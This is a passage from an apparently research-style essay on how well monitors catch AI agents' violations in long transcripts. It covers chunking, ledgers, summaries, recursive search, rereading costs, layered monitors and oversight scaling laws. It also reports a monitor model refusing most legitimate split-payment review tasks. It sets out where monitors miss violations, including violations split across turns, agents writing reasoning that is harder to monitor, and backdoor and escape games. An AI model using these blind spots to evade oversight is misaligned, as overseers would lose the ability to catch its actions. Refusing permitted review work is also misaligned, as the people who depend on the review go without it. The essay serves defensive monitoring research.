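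### Violations that cross a boundary

No threshold helps if no single piece contains the violation, as with the three $90 purchases. Such problems can arise even in short conversations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the defects of a food and drink ordering agent by how much of the conversation a reader needs to recognize them:

| Defect | What a reader needs | How often the automated judge caught it |
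| --- | --- | --- |
| An invented statistic | One turn | Sometimes |
| A reply in the wrong language | One turn | Sometimes |
| An item in the cart that doesn't belong there | Several turns | Rarely |
| An order placed without a clear confirmation | Several turns | Very rarely |
| Losing track of what the customer is confirming | The whole session | Almost never |

In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should place the order depends on what the customer added earlier. In another, the customer asks the price of a flat white, then asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm "my order". A reader who sees only the last turn can't tell what "my order" refers to.

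The table may understate how well judges combine information from different turns. The researchers mainly counted a defect as caught when the conversation failed the company's automatic quality check, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The check failed none of 220 conversations, although the judge behind it had written a note about a possible bug in 125 of them. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of these under "brand voice" because none of its three categories fit. So the judge often detected defects that depend on earlier turns when it could read the whole conversation. A monitor that reads the conversation in chunks can't do this if the relevant turns fall in different chunks.

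The share of such defects is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately included many scenarios that produce them. Two people independently labeled 80 of the conversations, and 7 of the 8 defects they both found depended on more than one turn.

One remedy is to give each reader a short account of the current state along with its piece of the transcript. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, the order awaiting confirmation and any allergies the customer has declared, though they have not tested this. In the session where the agent made "test" point to the live database, a line stating what "test" currently refers to would let a reader who sees only the clean-up script recognize the violation, but someone would have to decide in advance to include that line.

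### Copying out the passages that matter

Another way to avoid boundaries is to have one model read the whole transcript and copy out suspicious passages for a second model to judge. The passages can come from steps hours apart. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a monitor that read only such passages had recall within about a point of one that read the full history. However, those transcripts were short, so picking the passages was easy.

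A good excerpt can be better than the whole record. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that reviews failed agent runs to identify which agent made the decisive error, at which step, and what type of error it was. A small classifier picks the most likely step from its wording, and a second classifier names the error type. The system got all three answers right in 77.5% of 6,257 runs when the second classifier read only the selected step, and in 69.3% when it read the full record, with the agent and step held fixed. Later steps often repeat an error or react to it, which may make its type harder to identify.

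The errors in that dataset were planted, and the runs averaged only six steps. The first classifier picked the right step 91% of the time. On 218 naturally occurring failures, in runs averaging 27 steps, it was right only 27% of the time. An excerpt chosen this way would usually have left out the decisive step. Monitoring is harder still, because a transcript may not contain an error at all.

### Separating the facts from the verdict

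Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested a version of this method in which the first model fills in a form instead of copying out passages:

1. One model reads the whole transcript and records specific facts in a short ledger, such as who received a payment. Its prompt describes it as a neutral log parser.
2. Another model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

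In the test, an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers planted four kinds of violation:

- The agent sends money to an address that differs by one letter from the right one.
- The user asks the agent to pay the "Logistics Lead", who according to a file is Jake, but the agent pays Olivia.
- The agent splits a prohibited transfer of $9,500 into three payments of $3,100.
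- The user allows payments only from the resort budget, but the agent uses the dining budget.

Each malicious transcript had a harmless counterpart without the violation. The transcripts normally ran to 20,000 or 30,000 tokens, but extra email and file searches extended many of them to more than 50,000.

The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the malicious transcripts minus the average score of the harmless ones:

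Δ = μ(malicious) − μ(harmless).

If malicious transcripts score 4.2 on average and harmless ones 1.8, the gap is 2.4. A monitor that gives every transcript the same score, whether 1 or 4, has a gap of 0.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed whole transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, its gap was close to zero. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes gave harmless transcripts higher scores than malicious ones, a pattern Yang and colleagues call paranoia. With the ledger, Sonnet's gap stayed above 1.5 for most violations, even in the longest transcripts. All seven Claude models in the study got better at detecting payments from the wrong budget. The weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

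Length explains only part of the difference. The gap shrank sharply with length for the misspelled address and the split payment, but for the other two violations it was small at every length. Even with the ledger, the first model still has to read the whole transcript. The ledger probably helps because the first model has a specific question to answer.

The prompts support this explanation. For three of the four violations, the first model's prompt specifies what to check and requires a "PASS" or "FAIL". The second model is then instructed to give an explicit "FAIL" a score of at least 4, so in those cases it mostly converts the first model's verdict into a number. The whole-transcript monitor has a general prompt about concerning behavior, which includes the line "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious". A monitor that applies this line literally could treat a payment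 from the wrong budget as not suspicious. A fairer comparison would give the whole-transcript monitor the same specific questions. The results look much like those of Xu, whose monitors also improved when they had a rule to apply.

### What neutral wording leaves out

The split payment was the exception, because its ledger had no "PASS" or "FAIL". The first model is prompted to find every action in a "recurring expense cluster", count them and list the recipients and amounts. The resulting ledger might contain a category, the number 3 and three payments of $3,100, without mentioning that a single transfer of $9,500 would have been prohibited. The second model, instructed to rely only on the ledger, could reasonably classify these payments as three ordinary bills. Yang and colleagues found that the neutral presentation sometimes did not convey that the pattern was malicious, which lowered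 the suspicion scores.

They used neutral wording because, with the ordinary prompt, Haiku 4.5 refused to review between 80% and 100% of the split-payment transcripts, depending on their length. It apparently mistook the review for a request to help with money laundering. A possible solution is to keep the first prompt neutral but give the second model the payment rules, so that it can add up the amounts and compare the total with the limit.

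Several features of the test limit how well its results apply to real transcripts. The added searches were artificial, and in the longest group they made up more than half of the text for three of the violations but only 6% for the split payment, so it isn't clear that the same kind of padding made the split-payment transcripts long. The suspicion gap also doesn't determine recall. If half of the malicious transcripts score 5, the other half score 2 and every harmless one scores 2, the gap is 1.5, but a threshold of 4 misses half of the violations.

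The most serious limitation is that each violation had its own extraction prompt. A company with ten rules would have to run ten extractions on every transcript, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one per transcript would be almost 10%. A violation that nobody had anticipated would have no prompt, so the monitor would record the recipients of every payment but not what "test" refers to.

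### Summaries of summaries

A summarizer can work from a broader question, such as what the user was trying to do. In early 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. The method resembles the recursive summaries of books, with a person at the end:

1. A model reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a structured summary of a few hundred. The summary includes the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
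2. A model reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually from a single user. It reports on the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions.
3. If a reviewer who reads the report agrees that it may show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic wanted to find harm that is visible only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website could be a software test, but thousands of such requests could come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The monitor is also instructed to flag clearly harmful uses that aren't on its list, and it flagged one such use, attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

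Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge whether the use was harmful and 98% complete enough, counting those with minor flaws. These figures are high for a model from 2024, but they don't measure how many violations the full system catches. Sumers and colleagues say they compared the final harm ratings with human judgments, but they don't report recall.

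Evidence of repeated behavior should survive this process well. If a user has 300 interactions that all belong to a click farm and 2% of the summaries are inadequate, 294 good ones remain. But if a violation depends on one edit to a settings file, a single inadequate summary can hide it. As with the book summaries, even a summary that a rater would call complete may omit the edit. Random checks don't help much with rare events. If one of 300 interactions contains the harm, a reviewer who opens ten at random has about a 3% chance of seeing it.

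The reviewer can use the citations to check the original text and correct a false alarm, but not an omission, because the model cites only interactions it classified as relevant.

### Summaries that keep a running total

Some losses come from the summary's length rather than the summarizer's judgment. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) gave agents a task much like the purchase example. Each file contained a number and the name of the next file, and the agent had to report the sum of the numbers. When a model summarized the agent's history in about 400 words, the agent failed all six runs, at 30 and 60 files. Without the word limit, it succeeded in seven of ten runs. At 120 files, it succeeded in only three of ten, even without the limit.

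The researchers' own system uses an ordinary program to maintain a compact view of the run, with a running total. In runs with 120 files each, agents with this view succeeded in all 30, while agents with the full history succeeded in eight of 30. Agents with the full history also succeeded in all 30 runs when they were told to write notes at every step. In a smaller test, agents given a compact view with all the numbers but no total succeeded in four of ten runs. The total seems to have mattered more than the shorter text.

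A running total helps only if the task depends on that total. When the researchers changed the task so that the agent had to alternately add and subtract numbers, the ordinary sum was useless. At 60 files, the agent succeeded in three of ten runs with the compact view and six of ten with the full history. At 120 files, it never succeeded with either. Agents that wrote their own notes succeeded in nine of ten runs at that length, because they could record whatever the new task required. For a company that monitors purchases, a program's running total is more reliable when the rule is about totals, but a model's notes can adapt if the rule is about the order of events.

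A correct summary can still mislead its reader. In an earlier version of the system, agents failed in five of 30 runs even though they were shown the correct total. The view didn't make clear that the total already included the most recent number, so they added it again. After the researchers added a line stating which files the total covered, the agent succeeded in all five cases. A monitor that reads a summary alongside recent messages could make the same mistake and count a purchase twice.

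The same view helped readers who only wanted to know what an agent was doing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked Claude Sonnet 5 questions about 12 real sessions, such as which files the agent had touched. It scored 87% with the compact view and 48% with the last 100,000 characters of the raw record. But the questions covered the same fields as the view. Half of the sessions also ran to about six million tokens or more, so the model with the raw text never saw most of the record. The result provides little evidence about questions that the program's designers did not foresee.

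### Searching the record with code

A summary discards information before anyone knows whether it will matter. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by keeping the full text outside the model's context window:

1. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it up. The code can call a language model on any slice, including inside a loop over thousands of slices.
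3. The code stores the answers in new variables. The main model gets only the beginning of any long output, so its own context fills slowly.
4. The model repeats this until it has an answer.

The table compares this system with others on four tasks. In the compaction row, a model summarized the text whenever its context filled up. The coding agent (OpenCode) could search the text in a file. All four systems used GPT-5 for the final answer.

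| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Labeling and counting entries (131,000) | Finding pairs of entries (32,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive language model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

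Compaction did worst where the answer depended on nearly every entry, because a summary can't keep them all. It was also handicapped by having the much weaker GPT-5-nano write its summaries, to save money. On the first two tasks, the coding agent did slightly better than the recursive system, so most of the benefit there came from keeping the text in a file. Calling a model on slices of the text mattered more on the other two. Without those calls, the recursive system scored 36.0 instead of 56.0 on labeling and counting, and 43.9 instead of 58.0 on finding pairs. The pairs task had the shortest input, which fit easily into GPT-5's context window, so it was hard because of the number of combinations rather than the length.

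Violations spread across a transcript pose a similar problem. The main agent in the 13-million-token run made 554 tool calls, which form 153,181 pairs. Asking a model about each pair would take a lot of compute. A recursive monitor could instead have a model label each call with the database it affects and any setting it changes, then use ordinary code to match the labels. This would connect the edited settings file with the clean-up script, provided the monitor requested those labels.

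Later tests were less favorable. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the system with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on 20 questions per condition. Without the system, both models found a phrase hidden in a long text every time. With it, DeepSeek found the phrase 85% of the time and Kimi 90%. Differences of two or three questions could easily be due to chance, but DeepSeek fell further, to 70%, when the models it called could make recursive calls of their own. Its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. When asked about "magic numbers" in the text, the model once answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

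On the labeling and counting task, Kimi's score fell from 86.6 alone to 60.0 in the recursive system. DeepSeek's rose from 0 to 42.1, but Wang found that DeepSeek, when working alone, had worked out the answers and failed to give them in the required format. The gain therefore doesn't show that it read the text any better.

The effect of deeper recursion also varied in the original study. With GPT-5, allowing three levels of calls instead of one raised the score on pairs from 58 to 76. With Qwen3-Coder, adding a second level lowered the score on labeling and counting from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen's decline to errors in its code, which the extra calls multiplied. A weak monitor using this system might therefore replace missed commands with failed searches.

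None of these tasks involved monitoring. The closest evidence is from work on diagnosing agents' failures. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), repeated searches consistently gave better diagnoses than asking a model to reconsider its first answer on the two benchmarks with the longest logs. On the two with shorter logs, the first answer already covered most of the available evidence. The extra time and cost of repeated searches are therefore easier to justify for a day-long session than for a short one.

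## Whether oversight improves as context capacity grows

If next year's monitor could read a 500,000-token session as reliably as today's monitors read a short one, a company could give it the whole session instead of relying on excerpts, summaries and searches. A larger advertised context window helps only if the effective context length for monitoring also grows enough to keep pace with the length of transcripts.

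A new monitor can be better than its predecessor at every session length and still miss more violations as a share of the total, if a larger proportion of violations now occur in long sessions. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations in sessions of up to 100,000 tokens and 60% in longer ones, and a tenth of all violations occur in the longer sessions. It catches 87% overall. Its successor catches 95% and 75%, but by then agents work for longer and half of all violations occur in the longer sessions, so it catches 85% overall.

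### Windows and scores

OpenAI's largest context window grew about 500-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4.1 in 2025, but has barely grown since. *LLM context limits*, a community list, gives GPT-4.1 a window of 1,048,000 tokens. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, but a monitor using it can read at most 922,000 because the window must also hold the model's output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a million tokens for that model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to a million for a model from the generation before Gemini 4.

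Scores on long inputs have improved much more. A common test is OpenAI's MRCR v2, which gives the model a long conversation containing several identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject. The model must reproduce the reply to a particular request. Another test, GraphWalks, fills the input with a list of connections between points. In its harder version, the model must find every point that is a given number of connections from a starting point.

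| Test | Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR v2 with eight requests (256,000 to 512,000 tokens, then 512,000 to a million) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, harder version (256,000 tokens, then a million) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| The same | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The MRCR scores come from OpenAI. The GraphWalks scores are from Anthropic's system card as quoted by Agentpedia, a site about AI agents. Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but a more limited release.

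If the required score is 90%, Sol's effective context length on MRCR is between half a million and a million tokens, while Astra's is about a million or more. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. That seems reasonable based on this test.

The GraphWalks results are less encouraging for oversight. In an easier version, the model only has to find the points directly connected to a given one, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. In the harder version, it must combine connections from different parts of the input, and it scored 18 points lower at the same length. If the required score is 90, Mythos 5 has an effective context length of about a million tokens on the easier task but well under that on the harder one. Connecting an edited settings file with a clean-up script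 resembles the harder task.

High scores are also weak evidence of performance on inputs longer than those tested. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports nearly perfect results for GPT-5.2, but its window held only 256,000 tokens, so the results stopped there. GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens, and tests then showed a decline beyond 256,000. Astra's performance could decline similarly past a million tokens, which would matter to anyone hoping that a larger window will soon fit the 13-million-token research run.

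New models do not always improve on older ones. CodingFleet's *The Context Window Lie* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens, while the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2%. It attributes the drop to calibration. A company that upgraded its monitor automatically could have unknowingly made it worse at reading long sessions. Published scores may also overstate a monitor's performance in practice, because OpenAI reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort, and a company that reviews thousands of sessions may choose a lower level to save money.

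The newest models are harder to compare. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its latest general model, has results for more than a dozen benchmarks, but none for long inputs. The Astra scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and may not apply to it.

### Tests of monitoring

Neither MRCR nor GraphWalks measures monitoring, because the prompts in both specify what to look for. Better tests exist, but they mostly examine variables other than transcript length. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) aims to measure how well monitors detect sabotage and what makes an agent easier or harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* varies the size of the models and how much they reason. It found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it had more compute for reasoning, and that the extra compute helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

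The same paper found that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor. The longer reasoning probably contains more evidence about what the agent is doing, so this finding need not conflict with context rot. Hours of routine work around a delete command add tokens without adding evidence about that command. The paper also found that monitoring improved when the agent was asked follow-up questions and the monitor could read the reasoning behind its answers. For a long session, asking questions could take much less compute than rereading the transcript, although an agent that has hidden something may also hide it in its answers.

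The agents being monitored also change with each generation. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. It thinks this is because Astra has more control over its reasoning on simple tasks and can solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require. If a company upgrades both its agent and its monitor to Astra, the monitor will retrieve more from long inputs, but the agent's transcripts may contain less evidence, which retrieval scores don't measure.

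### How quickly agents' runs are growing

There seems to be no public record of how the length of typical agent transcripts has changed from year to year. Martin and Roger give lengths for earlier monitoring benchmarks and for coding transcripts, but these are different collections, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

Developers' descriptions of their newest agents suggest that the longest runs are growing quickly. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. Pilditch and colleagues write that an agent on a research task may run for days or weeks and generate billions of tokens. In their 13-million-token example, each sub-agent produced about 146,000 tokens on average. At that rate, a thousand sub-agents would produce 146 million tokens, almost 160 times what Astra can read at once.

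Each of those sub-agents' transcripts would still fit easily in a monitor's context window. If a violation happens within one sub-agent's work, the length of the full run hardly matters, except that more transcripts mean more false alarms. Violations that involve several sub-agents are harder to catch, because the window would have to grow enormously to hold all their transcripts together.

A few very long runs can also account for much of an agent's activity. Suppose a company has 9,900 sessions of 100,000 tokens and 100 sessions of 13 million. The long sessions are 1% of the total but contain 57% of the tokens. If violations occur in proportion to the amount of work, a monitor that is reliable on 99% of sessions could be unreliable for more than half of the violations. The long sessions' share of violations might be even higher, because OpenAI found that a long-running model's persistence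 gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### The cost of reading a run again and again

Reviewing a session at several points lets a monitor intervene before it ends, and Martin and Roger found that this also catches more violations. However, it requires a lot of rereading.

Take a run of 200 steps with 2,500 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens in total. If the monitor rereads everything so far after each step, it reads 2,500 tokens the first time, 5,000 the second time and so on. For *n* steps of *s* tokens, the total is

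*s* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = 2,500 × 20,100 = 50.25 million tokens,

about a hundred times the length of the run. If it reviews only every *k*th step, the total is

*s* · *n*(*n*/*k* + 1)/2,

which is 5.25 million tokens for *k* = 10. Checking every tenth step therefore saves almost 90% of the reading. In exchange, the monitor first sees a harmful step up to nine steps late, or 4.5 steps on average. That may be acceptable for a gradual problem but not for a command that deletes customer records.

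The price rises faster than the number of tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, but twice that for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. It also offers caching, which stores text the model has already processed. Reading cached text again costs a tenth of the normal price, while storing new text costs 25% more. The table applies these prices to the 200-step run and leaves out the monitor's instructions and output.

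| When the monitor reviews the run | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once, at the end | 0.5 million | $10 | no benefit |
| After every tenth step | 5.25 million | $91 | $18 |
| After every step | 50.25 million | $858 | $94 |

For 10,000 runs of this length, a single review at the end would cost about $100,000, and a review after every step about $940,000 even with caching. If each review used a thousand tokens of reasoning and output, each run in the last row would cost roughly $12 more.

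These costs vary a lot between developers. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text with Fable 5.2, so the cached part of the last row would cost about $10 instead of $85. At that price, frequent review of a half-million-token session is affordable. In the near future, cheaper rereading may improve oversight more than a larger window would.

However, caching works only when the beginning of the input stays the same, so a company that rearranges the transcript by task before each review, as the evidence graph does, would lose much of the saving. Even with caching, the total number of tokens read grows with the square of the run's length. Doubling a run from 200 to 400 steps raises the total from 50.25 million tokens to 200.5 million. After step 368, the transcript no longer fits in Astra's input.

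A monitor could avoid this by reading only the newest step and notes on the earlier ones. With 2,000 tokens of notes, it would read 900,000 tokens over the 200 steps, regardless of caching. But like other summaries, the notes might leave out a detail that becomes important later.

### How OpenAI combines several methods

In early 2026, an OpenAI monitor based on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents and flagged misaligned behavior within 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless trajectories would give human reviewers 1,000 false alarms to check if it reviewed ten million of them.

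By October, OpenAI had a system with four automated layers:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

People then respond to what the system finds. For long records, this arrangement is valuable largely because a company can spend little on most of the text and a lot on a small part. Probes are cheap enough to run on everything, but both probes and the model-based reviewer can fail on long inputs. An agent that can search the record and follow up on what it finds is the most promising option for finding a violation spread across the record.

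The weakness of any such arrangement is that violations missed by an earlier layer may never reach a later one. Suppose each of four layers passes on 95% of the real violations it receives. Then only about 81% of violations (0.95⁴) reach a person. If the layers pass on 10%, 20%, 20% and 25% of the harmless sessions they receive, just 0.1% of harmless sessions get through. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the reviewer would get about 10 false alarms instead of 200, which is a big improvement, and about 16 of the 20 violations instead of 18, which is a small loss of recall.

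If longer sessions reduced the first layer's recall from 95% to 50% while the other layers' recall stayed the same, only 43% of violations would reach a person. Even an excellent investigative agent could not catch the violations that the first layer discarded. The company could at least estimate how many violations the first layer misses by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions directly to the investigative agent.

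OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Testing on recorded incidents shows whether the system would catch them if they happened again, but it covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Auditing ordinary traffic can find new kinds of violation, though it needs a large sample when violations are rare.

### What outsiders can learn about these systems

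*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what companies publish about monitors that review an agent's actions after it has taken them, and concludes that outsiders can't assess how well these systems work overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts with planted harmful actions, but not how often those transcripts make it through later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases, and they seem especially likely to miss a subtle change in the middle of a long session.

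GovAI recommends that companies report

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment,
- the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review,
- the share of those that reviewers escalate, and
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a company might face. The third figure is easy to overlook, but it matters because the reviewer can also miss attacks. If 81% of attacks reach a reviewer who recognizes 80% of them, the company responds to only 65%.

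None of these recommendations includes reporting results separately for different transcript lengths. Realistic attacks would include some in long sessions, but a single average could hide a steep decline in recall. For example, a company that caught 86 of 90 attacks in short sessions and 2 of 10 in long ones would report 88% recall, despite missing four out of five attacks in long sessions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors working on site could in principle plant violations in long transcripts and follow them through to human review. This could address much of GovAI's complaint, depending on what the assessors publish.

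Accurate figures about monitors also affect how well a company understands its models, because monitoring during training and deployment is one of the ways it learns how aligned they are, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains. Suppose an older model commits a violation in 1% of sessions and the monitor catches 90% of the violations, so the company observes a rate of 0.9%. If a newer model works in longer sessions and commits a violation in 1.5% of them, but the monitor catches only half of the violations, the observed rate would fall to 0.75% and the newer model would appear safer although it behaves worse.

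### What Transect gives the person who reads last

Transect, a system described by Pilditch and colleagues and released by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, arranges a run on a timeline so that a person can decide what to inspect, instead of producing a verdict. Ordinary programs extract recorded events, such as tool use and context compactions, and a language model labels what the agent was doing at each point. Every label links to the place in the transcript it came from.

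Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each output five times, each time reading only that output and up to three on either side. Each output was therefore read at most 35 times per set of labels, however long the run became, so the total amount of reading grows in proportion to the run's length instead of its square. Merging neighboring outputs with the same label left 129 phases on the main timeline. A person can look through these in a few minutes, whereas reading everything would take 650 hours.

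With such a narrow view, the model can't connect an edit with a clean-up script 300 steps later. Programs can recover some of these connections. One found the 922 cases of shared file access, 346 of which linked one sub-agent to another. If one sub-agent had edited the settings file and another had read it, the reviewer might see a line between them. But the program missed some file access through shell commands, which is how a clean-up script would probably read its settings. Pilditch and colleagues also could not determine the purpose of 558 of the 922 accesses.

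The timeline also shows what is missing. Only two of the 580 outputs had the label for forming hypotheses, which is surprising for a research project. Someone reading individual excerpts would probably miss this. However, each output could have only one main label, so the agent may have formed hypotheses while doing something else, and Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the activity was absent. A reviewer checking whether the agent ever asked for permission would face the same uncertainty.

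Transect looks useful for someone who already has a reason to examine a run. There is less reason to think it would find violations nobody suspected. The paper presents one run and doesn't measure how many problems reviewers find when they use the timeline or how much time it saves them.

### Whether scaling laws for oversight include length

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players. If *E*_G and *E*_H are their ratings in a particular game, the Guard wins with probability

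*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability. Below some level, the model can't play properly and its rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises linearly until further ability no longer helps. The slopes differ between games. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same, which is good for oversight. When the Houdini had to hide a backdoor in a program, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. More capable Houdinis weren't better at deceiving the Guard, but they more often produced a backdoor that worked.

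Engels and colleagues then consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, they estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a company.

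The model has variables for ratings, slopes, gaps in ability and the number of steps in the chain, but none for the length of the record. The games were also short, with backdoors in single programs from coding competitions and a simulated escape that lasted five rounds. The estimates therefore don't apply directly to a monitor reading a 500,000-token transcript.

Length would be easy to add. Suppose the Guard loses λ rating points each time the record doubles in length from a starting length *L*₀:

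*E*_G(*L*) = *E*_G − λ log₂(*L*/*L*₀).

Going from 5,000 to 500,000 tokens takes about 6.6 doublings. If the two sides are equal at 5,000 tokens and λ is 10, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 41% at 500,000. If λ is 50, it falls to 13%, a larger drop than many differences between model generations would cause. In a chain of three steps, reducing the Guard's chance from 80% to 70% at each step would lower the overall chance from 51% to 34%.

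Nobody knows what λ is for current monitors, and it may not be constant, since the two monitors that collapsed in Xu's experiment did so abruptly. An agent can also lose track of its own plan during a long run, so the Houdini may need a penalty as well. If both sides lost the same number of points, length would not affect who wins.

### A test of capacity against length

Measuring this relationship requires a test that varies length separately from everything else, with several generations of monitor. For a monitor of generation *g*, the quantity of interest is

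*R*_g(*L*, *x*, *v*) = P(score ≥ τ_g(*L*) | violation of type *v* at position *x* in a transcript of length *L*).

As in the earlier test for a single reader, the threshold τ keeps the false positive rate at 2%, and the violations are the same at every length. One reasonable design would use

- lengths of 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens,
- violations near the beginning, in the middle and near the end,
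- local violations, as well as spread-out ones whose steps move further apart as the transcript grows, and
- at least three generations of models from the same developer.

With 100 violations in each condition, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. With 1,000 harmless transcripts at each length, a measured false positive rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 1 point. One monitor would then process 1.7 billion tokens, at a cost of about $30,000 at Astra's standard prices, or half that with OpenAI's discount for work that can wait. A developer could easily afford this for every new model.

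The tester should also ask each monitor a direct question about the same transcripts, such as whether the agent deleted rows from the production database. If newer models answer the direct question better but their recall without it stays the same, then progress on retrieval tests isn't carrying over to monitoring. If both improve, retrieval scores would be a more useful guide to monitoring performance.

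To find out whether oversight is improving, the company would combine these results with its own traffic. Let *w*(*L*) be the estimated share of violations in sessions of length *L*. Averaged over positions and types, overall recall is

Σ *w*(*L*) *R*_g(*L*).

The company should recalculate this whenever it changes the monitor or the agent, because a new agent that works for longer changes *w* even if the monitor stays the same. Sessions too long for any window need a separate test of the full system, including excerpts, searches and human reviewers, because there is no single reader whose recall could be measured.
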